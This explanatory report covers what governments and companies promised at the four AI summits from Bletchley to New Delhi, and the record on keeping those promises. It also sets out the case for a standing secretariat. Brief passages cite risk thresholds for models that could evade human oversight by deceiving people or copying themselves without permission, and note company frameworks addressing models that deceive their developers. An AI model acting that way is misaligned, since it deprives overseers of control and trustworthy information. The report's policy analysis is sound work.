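# Follow-through on AI summit commitments and the case for a secretariat

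## What are the AI summits, and what is a secretariat?

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where governments and AI companies discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence and issue declarations and pledges. Four have taken place: at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The host changes each time, and the series has no permanent staff. By the time a promise falls due, the officials who negotiated it may well have moved to other jobs.

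### The four summits

Rishi Sunak, then the UK's Prime Minister, called the first AI summit. His government announced on 7 June 2023, while he was in Washington for talks with President Biden, that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the speed of AI development and a warning from dozens of experts, a week earlier, that AI could endanger humanity much as pandemics or nuclear weapons could. Sunak wanted countries, companies and researchers to agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most serious risks. Ministers also wanted to promote Britain's own position, ranking it third in the world in AI, behind the US and China, and arguing that leaving the EU let it act faster.

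The week after the summit ended, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare it for Sunak, gave MPs a more technical reason for holding it so quickly, recorded in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model then used in the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected developers to release models in 2024 that had cost ten to a hundred times as much, and nobody, including the developers, could say beforehand what those models would be able to do.

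The meeting at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 produced the Bletchley Declaration, endorsed by the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China. On the first day, the UK government (2023) also confirmed South Korea and France as the next hosts. Clifford called it "a bit of a coup" that South Korea would hold its summit after six months instead of twelve, because he worried that a slower process would fall behind the technology.

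Korea and the UK organised the Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 together. Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol co-chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and digital ministers met in person on the second, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024). *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, notes that the guest list was the same as at Bletchley. The programme was wider than Bletchley's, and the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists innovation and inclusivity as priorities alongside safety.

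France took the series further from its starting point. Clifford had told the MPs that both later hosts accepted the job on the understanding that it was "the AI safety summit", though they would choose the focus. The French called their meeting, on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to promote investment and the adoption of AI. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* put attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, compared with a cap of 100 people at Bletchley. Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration. The US did not sign, nor did the UK, which had founded the series fifteen months before. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits.

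However, India held another summit, the AI Impact Summit, on 16–20 February 2026. These dates are from *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026), a set of proposals from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology ran the summit, and Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum* welcomed it as the first in the series hosted by a Global South country. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

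### How a host makes a summit

The host is the government that organises the summit, and in this series it has unusual freedom. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, described the selection of hosts as ad hoc, with no fixed rotation and no vote. Once chosen, the host decides whom to invite and sets the agenda. Writing before the New Delhi summit, Velasco and colleagues observed that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities.

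Much of the work falls to a sherpa, the official who negotiates a summit's texts on behalf of a head of government. Sunak appointed Clifford and Jonathan Black as sherpas for Bletchley. Black had already been Britain's sherpa at the G7 and the G20, two groups of large economies. The UK government asked the two men to rally the leading AI nations, companies and experts before the autumn. When they opened formal talks with other countries and some AI developers, the government published five objectives for the summit.

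Negotiators of such a text have to find wording that every invited government can endorse. Clifford would not tell the MPs who had argued for what. But he said the hardest subjects to agree on included whether developers should release powerful models openly, for anyone to copy and modify, and how much the word "safety" should cover. He also mentioned the position of countries that use AI but do not build it. The meaning of "frontier AI" had also been contentious at the outset.

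Frontier AI now generally means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. The companies that made pledges at Seoul adopted a very similar definition, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Because the definition is relative, a model at the frontier in 2023 drops out of the category as stronger ones appear, and a promise about frontier AI comes to apply to systems that nobody had seen when the signatories made it.

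When the text is ready, ministers or leaders endorse it. There is often more than one text because different groups meet separately. At Bletchley, all 28 countries agreed to the declaration on the first day. On the second day, ministers from all 28 countries continued in one session while Sunak chaired a smaller one on testing AI models. The UK government (2023) listed the smaller session's participants as the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China did not take part. Clifford said this was because intrusive safety testing called for countries with long-standing security co-operation, and denied that there had been a quarrel.

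Seoul also produced several documents with different signatories. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, while 27 countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement. The companies signed their own text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. No single document lists everything that was promised at Seoul.

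The host also writes the official account of the meeting, as the UK government did in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The host then dismantles the summit operation. At Bletchley, this operation included more than ten temporary structures in the park and an accreditation centre in the Milton Keynes stadium, all set up within what FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit* calls "a few short months".

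The people left nearly as quickly. On Wednesday 8 November 2023, six days after the summit closed, Clifford told the MPs that Friday would be his last day. He had joined the department about ten weeks earlier. Black was on leave from the civil service for an Oxford fellowship, and Clifford believed that Black was returning to the fellowship. The MP Aaron Bell asked whether someone should hold the role permanently if summits were to be held every six months. Emran Mian, the senior official at the hearing, replied that the department was considering what capability it needed but had "not made decisions about leadership going forward".

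By April 2024 the UK had two new people in charge of preparing for Seoul: Imran Shafi, its director of AI policy, and Henry de Zoete, the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Both already worked on AI inside government, and Clifford had praised the officials who stayed behind, so some knowledge of Bletchley remained after he left. But that knowledge was held within the UK government, whose turn as host was about to end.

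### Why the texts do not bind

Governments agree to be bound by a treaty, usually by signing it and then ratifying it at home. They don't do this for summit declarations. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Bletchley Declaration was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations beyond being a public statement. He said the companies that had made an agreement on testing could also abandon it: "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow." The government's position, however, was that they had entered into it in good faith.

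There are decent reasons to work this way. A declaration needs no parliamentary vote, so Britain could go from an announcement in June to an agreed text in November. Clifford also thought it was important to find some common ground between the US and China, and acknowledged that this meant keeping the declaration fairly general. A binding text would have taken much longer, if the two countries had signed one at all.

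A state that breaks a treaty can face a formal complaint from the other parties, and some treaties set up a body to hear it. Nobody can take a government to court over a summit declaration, but a signatory may still keep its word to protect its reputation. That pressure only works if somebody checks whether it has. Summit commitments (statements that a named government or company will do something) therefore depend heavily on follow-through, the work of carrying them out, reporting on them and settling the next step.

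### What a secretariat is

A secretariat is a staff that serves a series of meetings and stays in place when the host changes. Day to day, it keeps the papers, circulates drafts and knows whom to contact in each government. A host's temporary team does many of the same things, often with more people and more political weight, but it answers to one government and exists for one event. A secretariat answers to the participants as a group, or at least to successive hosts.

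People also use "secretariat" more loosely. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 memo, describes the series as still relying on "an ad hoc secretariat", informal structures and host-driven agendas. Such a secretariat is close to what a host's temporary team already provides.

In most international bodies, the staff came before the summits. For example, governments signed the UN climate convention, which set up a secretariat that now organises the yearly climate conferences. The AI summits began as meetings with no founding agreement, which Velasco and colleagues describe as a "reverse" path to an institution. This kept the early costs low, but it also left the summits without a treaty or budget line that would automatically provide a staff.

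A troika is a lighter way to address the same problem. The past, present and next hosts coordinate, as they do in the G20, so that a government preparing its summit can ask the previous host what it agreed and why. This requires no new institution, but the members are governments with other business, and each leaves the troika in turn. Velasco and colleagues warned that arrangements this light can lead to patchy records and lost knowledge. In their 2025 memo, they still recommended a troika for the AI summits, alongside a small core team that would stay on from one summit to the next.

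One product of the summits does have its own staff. At Bletchley the governments agreed to commission a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Clifford told the MPs that experts nominated by the participating countries would supply the science, while a small secretariat in the UK's technology department would "physically type the report". The summits have changed host three times since then, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists a secretariat, at the UK AI Security Institute. But the job Clifford described was to produce a report, and it did not include following up on the summits' other commitments.

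The institute that houses this secretariat began as the UK's AI Safety Institute. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain's was the first, and according to TIME, the US, Singapore and Japan have since followed its example. Mian told the MPs that the government wanted one because companies rushing to market should not be "marking their own homework", and because the science of evaluating models was young enough to need public money. Several institutes have since changed their names, the British one within days of the Paris summit. They have permanent, expert staff who talk to the companies regularly, which could help with follow-through on summit commitments. But each institute belongs to its own government, and testing a model is a different job from checking whether a minister in another country has kept her word.

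Participants were initially meant to review follow-through at the summits themselves. Clifford described the two planned after Bletchley as "checkpoints" at which participants could ask how well they were living up to the declaration. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) provided for a limited number of participants to report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. The UK, which had collected those commitments, co-chaired the session. It has not co-hosted a summit since, but the UK government's website still has the official page for the companies' Seoul pledges, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which was last updated on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

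Suppose a company or ministry signs a commitment at a summit in New Delhi or Geneva. Six months later, the host's sherpa has moved on, and the next host is busy with its own agenda and may have had little to do with the wording. No one is clearly responsible for asking the signatory how the work is going.

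## What did governments and companies promise at each summit?

Anyone asking a signatory about its progress first has to work out what it promised. This takes some effort because most sentences in the summit texts are not promises.

A statement of principle records what the signatories jointly believe, and sets no deadline for them to meet. At Bletchley, for example, governments affirmed that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. A commitment is checkable if an outsider could find out, by a known date, whether the party kept it. The UK's commitment at Bletchley to have a scientific report published before the next summit is checkable because anyone could see, when that summit began, whether the report had been published.

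Many sentences fall in between. Governments "resolve", "plan" or "intend" to act, often "as appropriate". At Seoul, ministers planned to share datasets for evaluating AI models, as appropriate. A ministry that shared one dataset with one ally in five years could reasonably claim to have kept its word. Such sentences are promises because someone has undertaken to act, but nobody could show that a government had broken one.

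### Bletchley: a declaration, a report and a statement on testing

The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 mostly describes the problem. Its signatories singled out the most capable general-purpose models as a particular source of risk. They worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). This was notable agreement on the facts for a text that both the US and China endorsed.

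It contains much less about what anybody would do. The signatories resolved to work together on trustworthy AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of research on frontier safety, and keep up a global dialogue. All four resolutions apply to the group as a whole, and none has a date.

The signatories also set themselves an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies in response, including tools for safety testing and expertise inside government. They added that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law, so a country that did very little could still say it was following the agenda. No company signed the Declaration, and governments only encouraged developers to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

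The only date is in the last sentence, in which the signatories look forward to meeting again in 2024. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, nearly a year after the summit.

The commitment to a scientific report was much firmer. The UK government's *State of the Science Report* (2023), a separate statement the UK issued as chair on the second day, set out who would produce the report and how. Bengio would have a group of academics to support him and an advisory panel of representatives from the countries at the summit and other partners. They were to summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, without doing new research or recommending policies, and to publish before the next summit. The statement's list of countries includes Mexico, which is missing from the Declaration's list, so 29 countries supported the report.

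Few promises in the series are as specific as this one. A single government, the UK, took responsibility for it and said what would be produced, when it would appear and who would do the administrative work. Nobody was assigned to check that the promise was kept, but anyone could see whether the report had been published. The UK was vaguer about what should happen after publication, saying only that the analysis would inform policymakers and the UN's advisory body on AI.

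The smaller session on testing AI models, also on 2 November, produced its own chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The countries present were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, alongside the EU. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the statement, the participants agreed that the risks of new models need rigorous assessment before and after release.

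In the statement, the companies joined the governments in recognising "the importance" of collaborating on testing, but no company undertook to give any government access to any particular model, before or after release. Participants acknowledged that developers were responsible for testing their own models, and that governments had an increasing role in seeing that outsiders evaluated them too. The UK government's press release fairly described the direction as a move away from leaving responsibility for safety solely with the companies.

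The governments' own plans were more specific, though heavily qualified. They would invest in public testing capability, depending on their circumstances. They would share results with countries where a company was going to release a model, if this was safe and appropriate. They also planned to develop best practices, arrange secondments, set up research collaborations and work towards shared testing methods. They would develop shared standards "in due course", but they set no date.

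Only the UK gave itself a milestone. It had just launched its AI Safety Institute, and said the institute's first task was to build its evaluation process in time for the next generation of models, including those that companies would release in 2024. It would then help other countries develop their own testing capability.

### Seoul: three texts from governments

Leaders representing the same ten countries and the EU that had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. The nine-paragraph declaration is the least demanding of the summit's three government texts and sets no deadlines. In it, the leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, supported the creation of AI safety institutes, and noted the companies' commitments without saying what governments would do about them. They also welcomed or acknowledged many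 other initiatives at the UN, the OECD and elsewhere.

The leaders went a little further in an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. They expressed a "shared ambition" to develop an international network to speed up AI safety research. They wrote only that steps "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and building evaluations together. They also intended to "report progress", which follow-through needs, but they didn't settle who would write the report, who would read it or how often it would appear.

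The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that carried on the work of Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. China, Brazil and Ireland did not sign, though all three had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. China's signature had been one of the main achievements at Bletchley.

The most important passage is about risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which a model is not to be developed or released without further safeguards. Ministers said a model could cross a threshold if it were able to give non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify where the risk would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration"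 before the Paris summit.

That sentence specifies who is responsible, what they will produce and by when, so an outsider could have looked for the proposals in February 2025. But the promise is very weak. The ministers planned only to collaborate, they described the proposals as an ambition, and any proposals would be "for consideration" by a body they didn't name.

The UK government, as host, described the agreement more boldly. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, it wrote that countries were agreeing for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds" for frontier AI. The ministers had aimed only to develop proposals, which they could have done with a discussion paper, and they had not written that the thresholds would be shared. A journalist who relied on the press release would have expected 27 countries to come to Paris with a common limit that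 no model should exceed.

Elsewhere in the statement, ministers wrote that they were "committed" to supporting an environment for innovation, promoting education about AI and supporting advances in the technology. There is no obvious way to fail at any of these. They used the weaker words "plan" and "ambition" for the thresholds, where failure was possible. They also planned to collaborate on safety testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes, but set no date.

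Ministers also acknowledged an interim version of the scientific report and looked forward to the final one before Paris. The UK had promised the report for this summit, so the deadline for the full version had slipped by one summit.

### Seoul: what the companies signed

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the most detailed promises in the series. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025, the UK government added four companies to the official list, bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified them as Nvidia, Magic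 AI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

All the companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's public policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it does when those risks grow too large. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), said companies would do this "where they have not done so already". OpenAI, for example, had adopted its framework the year before.

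The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices. They said they would try to break their own systems to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers needed to run a copy. They would also encourage outsiders to report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish their models' capabilities and limits, and research the risks to society. The list has no deadlines, and some of it, such as "work toward information sharing", commits them to very little.

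The main part has eight numbered clauses. According to the text in ETO's archive, the companies agreed under clause I to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the system's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider results from outside evaluators and governments, as appropriate.

Under Clause II, each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless something reduces it, and monitor how close its models are to them. It would explain how it had chosen the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. Governments and other trusted parties should have some input, and the thresholds should fit any international agreements that the company's home government has joined. In a note on definitions, the companies accepted that "it should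 be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". But they could define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of the risk, by the safeguards around the model or by the setting in which people would use it, so two companies could comply fully and still publish thresholds that nobody could compare.

Clause III requires companies to describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the threshold, such as changes to a model's behaviour or stronger security for its weights.

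Under clause IV, the companies would set out what they intend to do if a model reaches the threshold anyway. They would continue to develop or deploy it only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk that low, which is the strongest promise in any summit text.

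Suppose a company has written that it won't release a model that could give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. Its staff test a new model and find that it could. They train it to refuse such requests, add a filter and test it again. If they now judge that a novice would get little help, the company can release the model without breaking its promise. If they can't reduce the risk enough, the company must stop. The company itself drew the line, ran the tests and decided whether the filter was good enough.

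This makes the promise very hard to check from outside. A company might never disclose that it had shelved a model to comply with clause IV, and one that broke the clause would presumably say that its safeguards were adequate. The companies also agreed at the start that their approaches to all eight clauses might evolve, provided they explained the changes publicly. So a company can move its threshold as a model approaches it, publish its reasons and still comply with the text. There is a reasonable argument for this flexibility, because the science of measuring these risks was immature and a threshold set in 2024 could turn out to be badly drawn. But it means that the promise not to build a model depends on the company's current definition of "intolerable".

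The last four clauses cover companies' internal organisation and openness. Companies promised to keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier clauses (clause V) and to assign the necessary roles and resources (clause VI). They would be publicly transparent about implementation, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and would share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments (clause VII). They would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the companies' risks, frameworks and adherence to those frameworks (clause VIII), so a company could comply by stating that outsiders take no part.

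Anyone can check whether a company published its framework by 10 February 2025 and whether the framework contains a threshold, an explanation and an example, but very few people outside the company could know whether staff followed it when a valuable model was ready for release.

Several people welcomed the commitments in the UK's announcement and thought their success would depend on outside scrutiny. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, looked forward to discussing his company's framework alongside the others at the French summit. The companies had not asked France to organise such a discussion, and France had not promised to. Bengio welcomed the pledge to halt dangerous models but said that regulation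 would obviously have to accompany it.

### Paris: a broader statement with two absentees

The companies' deadline and the ministers' deadline both fell at the Paris summit. In the statement from that summit, leaders commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for progress on safety and wrote that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". They did not mention risk thresholds or safety frameworks. This is how a text agreed at one summit can set a deadline at the next and the next can pass over it without anyone having refused to do anything. (Who had met the deadlines is the subject of the sections that follow.)

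Instead the leaders affirmed six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on work, environmental sustainability and better international coordination. Most of their practical measures had already begun or were still very general. A group of founding members had launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI, to support work on data, computing power, training and audit. The leaders had discussed AI and energy, for the first time at one of these summits, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also recognised a need to learn more about AI's effects on jobs, through a network of observatories. They reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel at the UN.

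The leaders then named four other events at which to "follow up on our commitments": a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics hosted by Thailand and UNESCO, the World AI Conference and the AI for Good summit. They did not list the next summit in this series, even though its host, India, had co-chaired the Paris meeting. They also did not say which commitments to follow up at each event.

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French president's office published a longer list on the day itself, in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It has 73 numbered signatories, but it counts Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. It also includes international bodies such as the OECD, as well as Sciences Po, a university,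 and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same document names the nine founding members of the public interest platform: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

Press totals vary accordingly. *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, in the HR magazine HRD, gave 64, Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gave 63, and CSIS gave 61. The Canadian list is more useful for governments because it leaves out organisations that could not make promises on a state's behalf.

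No list of the Paris declaration's signatories includes the US or the UK. According to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), the Americans did not immediately explain their decision, while a spokesperson for the British Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. HRD reported that the British government also felt the declaration offered too little of practical use on global governance. That criticism has some support in the text. But the US was home to the company signatories with the largest models, and the UK had collected those companies' promises as a summit host.

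Smaller groups made some of the more concrete announcements alongside the main statement. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, led a new coalition for environmentally sustainable AI. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reported 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, ten countries and five international organisations. The partners joined for dialogue and joint initiatives but did not yet have a specific task. Asians in Tech's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work* (2025) reproduced a separate pledge about trustworthy AI at work.

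The International Energy Agency gave a specific date for its commitment. Its head, Fatih Birol, announced that the agency would launch its Observatory on Energy, AI and Data Centres two months later, on 10 April 2025, Climate Action reported. The observatory would gather data on AI's electricity demand and track the use of AI in the energy industry. The agency had a permanent staff that could do the work.

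### New Delhi: more signatures and voluntary initiatives

A year later, the US and the UK endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact, as did China and the EU, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026*, an article in the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal (Bhavsar, 2026). Neither the US nor the UK had signed the previous summit's statement.

The official count of signatories to the New Delhi declaration is 91, made up of 89 countries and two international organisations. India first announced 88, which its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, divided into 86 countries and two organisations, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Indian government's magazine, New India Samachar, also gave the total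 as 91 in March, in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Headlines about "91 nations" mistakenly count the two organisations as countries.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade, opens with a principle that translates as welfare and happiness for all. The participants described AI as an inflection point in the development of technology and called for further international cooperation. They organised their priorities into seven pillars, or "chakras", and safety, the subject of the whole first summit, was now part of one of them. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) listed the pillars as access to AI resources, growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient and resilient systems.

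The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the Global AI Impact Commons and the Trusted AI Commons were meant to turn these pillars into practice. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* described all three as deliverables of the summit and the Charter as a way to make AI more affordable. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, called the initiatives voluntary and non-binding. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), published by the Indian public broadcaster's News On AIR, reported that the endorsers took note of the Charter. This means they acknowledged that it exists without adopting it as their own policy or committing to use it.

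This probably helps to explain why the number of endorsers rose by half between Paris and New Delhi, and why they included the two most prominent countries that had refused to sign in Paris. A text is easier to sign when it commits its signatories to less. There may be other reasons, including a change in the text's subject. A general declaration endorsed by nearly ninety countries can be worth having, but the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much anyone has promised.

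Companies made separate pledges, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), published by Global Government Forum for civil servants, reported two of these pledges, whereas the Seoul commitments had eight clauses.

The Indian government also emphasised large numbers. NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reported Vaishnaw's statement that India had secured more than $250 billion in commitments to invest in infrastructure, and EnterpriseAM reported another $20 billion for advanced technology companies. A single investment pledge is easy to check in principle, by seeing whether the data centre is built, but checking a combined total requires a list of each investor's pledge and deadline. India also set a Guinness World Record when 250,946 people took a pledge on responsible AI within 24 hours.

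### The promises side by side

The table below lists fifteen of the most concrete promises from the four summits. A dash means the parties named no date, checker or next step in the text or its announcement, or wrote only "in due course" or "as appropriate". The New Delhi rows cover the initiatives that governments endorsed, but not the companies' two pledges.

| Who owes it | What they owe | By when | Who checks | Next step |
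|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: UK | A scientific report on frontier AI | Before the next summit | — | Inform the UN's advisory body on AI |
| Bletchley: UK AI Safety Institute | A working process for evaluating models | In time for models due in 2024 | — | Help other countries build testing capability |
| Bletchley: ten countries and the EU | Test results, shared with countries where a company will release the model | — | — | — |
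| Bletchley: ten countries and the EU | Shared standards for testing | — | — | — |
| Seoul: ten countries and the EU | An international network on AI safety science | — | — | — |
| Seoul: 27 countries and the EU | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Before the Paris summit | — | Consider the proposals |
| Seoul: 16 companies, later 20 | A safety framework from each | By the Paris summit | — | Explain later changes in public |
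| Seoul: 16 companies, later 20 | No model whose risks they cannot keep below the threshold | At all times | The company itself | — |
| Seoul: 16 companies, later 20 | A public account of how they carry out the commitments | — | — | — |
| Paris: nine founding members | Support for projects through the public interest AI platform | — | — | — |
| Paris: International Energy Agency | An observatory on energy, AI and data centres | 10 April 2025 | — | Gather data on AI's electricity needs |
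| Paris: signatories of the statement | A network of observatories on AI and jobs | — | — | — |
| New Delhi: endorsers, voluntarily | Use of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | — | — | — |
| New Delhi: endorsers, voluntarily | Work through the Global AI Impact Commons | — | — | — |
| New Delhi: endorsers, voluntarily | Work through the Trusted AI Commons | — | — | — |

The first two columns of the table are complete, but 33 of the 45 cells in the last three are empty. Of the fifteen promises, nine have no date and ten have no next step. Only one has anyone listed as checking it, and that is a company checking itself.

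The scientific report and the energy observatory hardly needed anyone to check on them, because the public could see whether they appeared. The lack of checking is much more serious for the companies' promise not to build a model they can't make safe and the governments' promise to share test results, because outsiders can see very little of what happens.

The share of promises with a date that an outsider could check falls from one summit to the next, from two out of four for Bletchley to two out of five for Seoul, one out of three for Paris and none out of three for New Delhi. With so few promises, percentages would mean little, and a different selection would change them. Splitting the safety frameworks into their separate parts would raise Seoul's share, and counting only what leaders signed in Paris would reduce that summit's share to zero, since the one date came from the energy agency.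 But it would be hard to find a selection that reversed the decline. The promises also differ in importance, and the companies' frameworks made Seoul the high point of the series for checkable promises, regardless of its share.

The parties made the next summit, rather than a calendar date, the deadline for three of the five dated promises: the scientific report, the threshold proposals and the safety frameworks. This is a sensible way to create pressure, because ministers and executives dislike arriving with nothing to show. But it works only if the next host puts the item on the agenda, and the signatories at Bletchley and Seoul left that to the host.

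## Have companies kept the promises they made at the summits?

The Seoul commitments are the best test of whether companies have kept their summit promises, because sixteen companies signed the same text and each had to publish a document by 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit. Several groups have since checked what the companies published. They mostly agree on which companies published something, but they agree much less on whether it was enough.

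### Before the deadline

Each company's safety framework was also supposed to show how the company was carrying out its other commitments. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reported that four companies had published a framework and another thirteen had promised one at Seoul. Sixteen companies had signed, so only three of them already had a framework, and the rest had about five months left to publish one.

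To help the signatories, the UK government announced that same month a conference for them in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November. Its AI Safety Institute would lead the event and the Centre for the Governance of AI would co-host it. According to *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit*, companies would present their frameworks in detail and discuss them with researchers over a day and a half. The government invited attendees to suggest topics in advance, such as how to set risk thresholds and the future of model evaluation. The US had arranged the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes in the same city on 20 and 21 November, so many of the governments' testing experts would be nearby.

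The conference was practical follow-through that no summit text had required, and Britain's turn as co-host had already ended in May. But the British government described it as a forum for exchanging ideas on best practice. Its announcement included no plan to check the companies' drafts or to publish a list of which companies were on track.

### Who published a framework

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped to popularise safety frameworks, keeps a list of the published ones. An early, undated version of the list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has eleven. Ten came from original signatories and one from Magic AI, one of the four companies that signed later. Seven signatories had published no framework. IBM and Samsung were harder to classify, because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung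 had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

By December 2025 the total was twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The only addition was Nvidia, another late signatory. So ten months after the deadline, none of the original signatories missing from the earlier list had been added.

| Signatories | Framework published by December 2025 | No framework for severe risks |
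|---|---|---|
| Original sixteen | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |
| Four later signatories | Magic AI, Nvidia | MiniMax, 01.ai |

All three Chinese signatories are in the right-hand column, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) pointed out. The other five are American, French, South Korean and Emirati, so the problem extends beyond China. Inflection AI is perhaps the most surprising company in the column, because Reid Hoffman had hoped to discuss its framework at the French summit.

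### One tracker, three scores

The Midas Project, an American non-profit that monitors technology companies, graded the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and announced the results nine days after the deadline. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project (2025) found that ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had left at least one component of the promise unfulfilled. It considered every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. It also gave some credit, for example to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing the use of their models for biological weapons and cyberattacks, as well as the danger of a model acting on its own or deceiving its developers.

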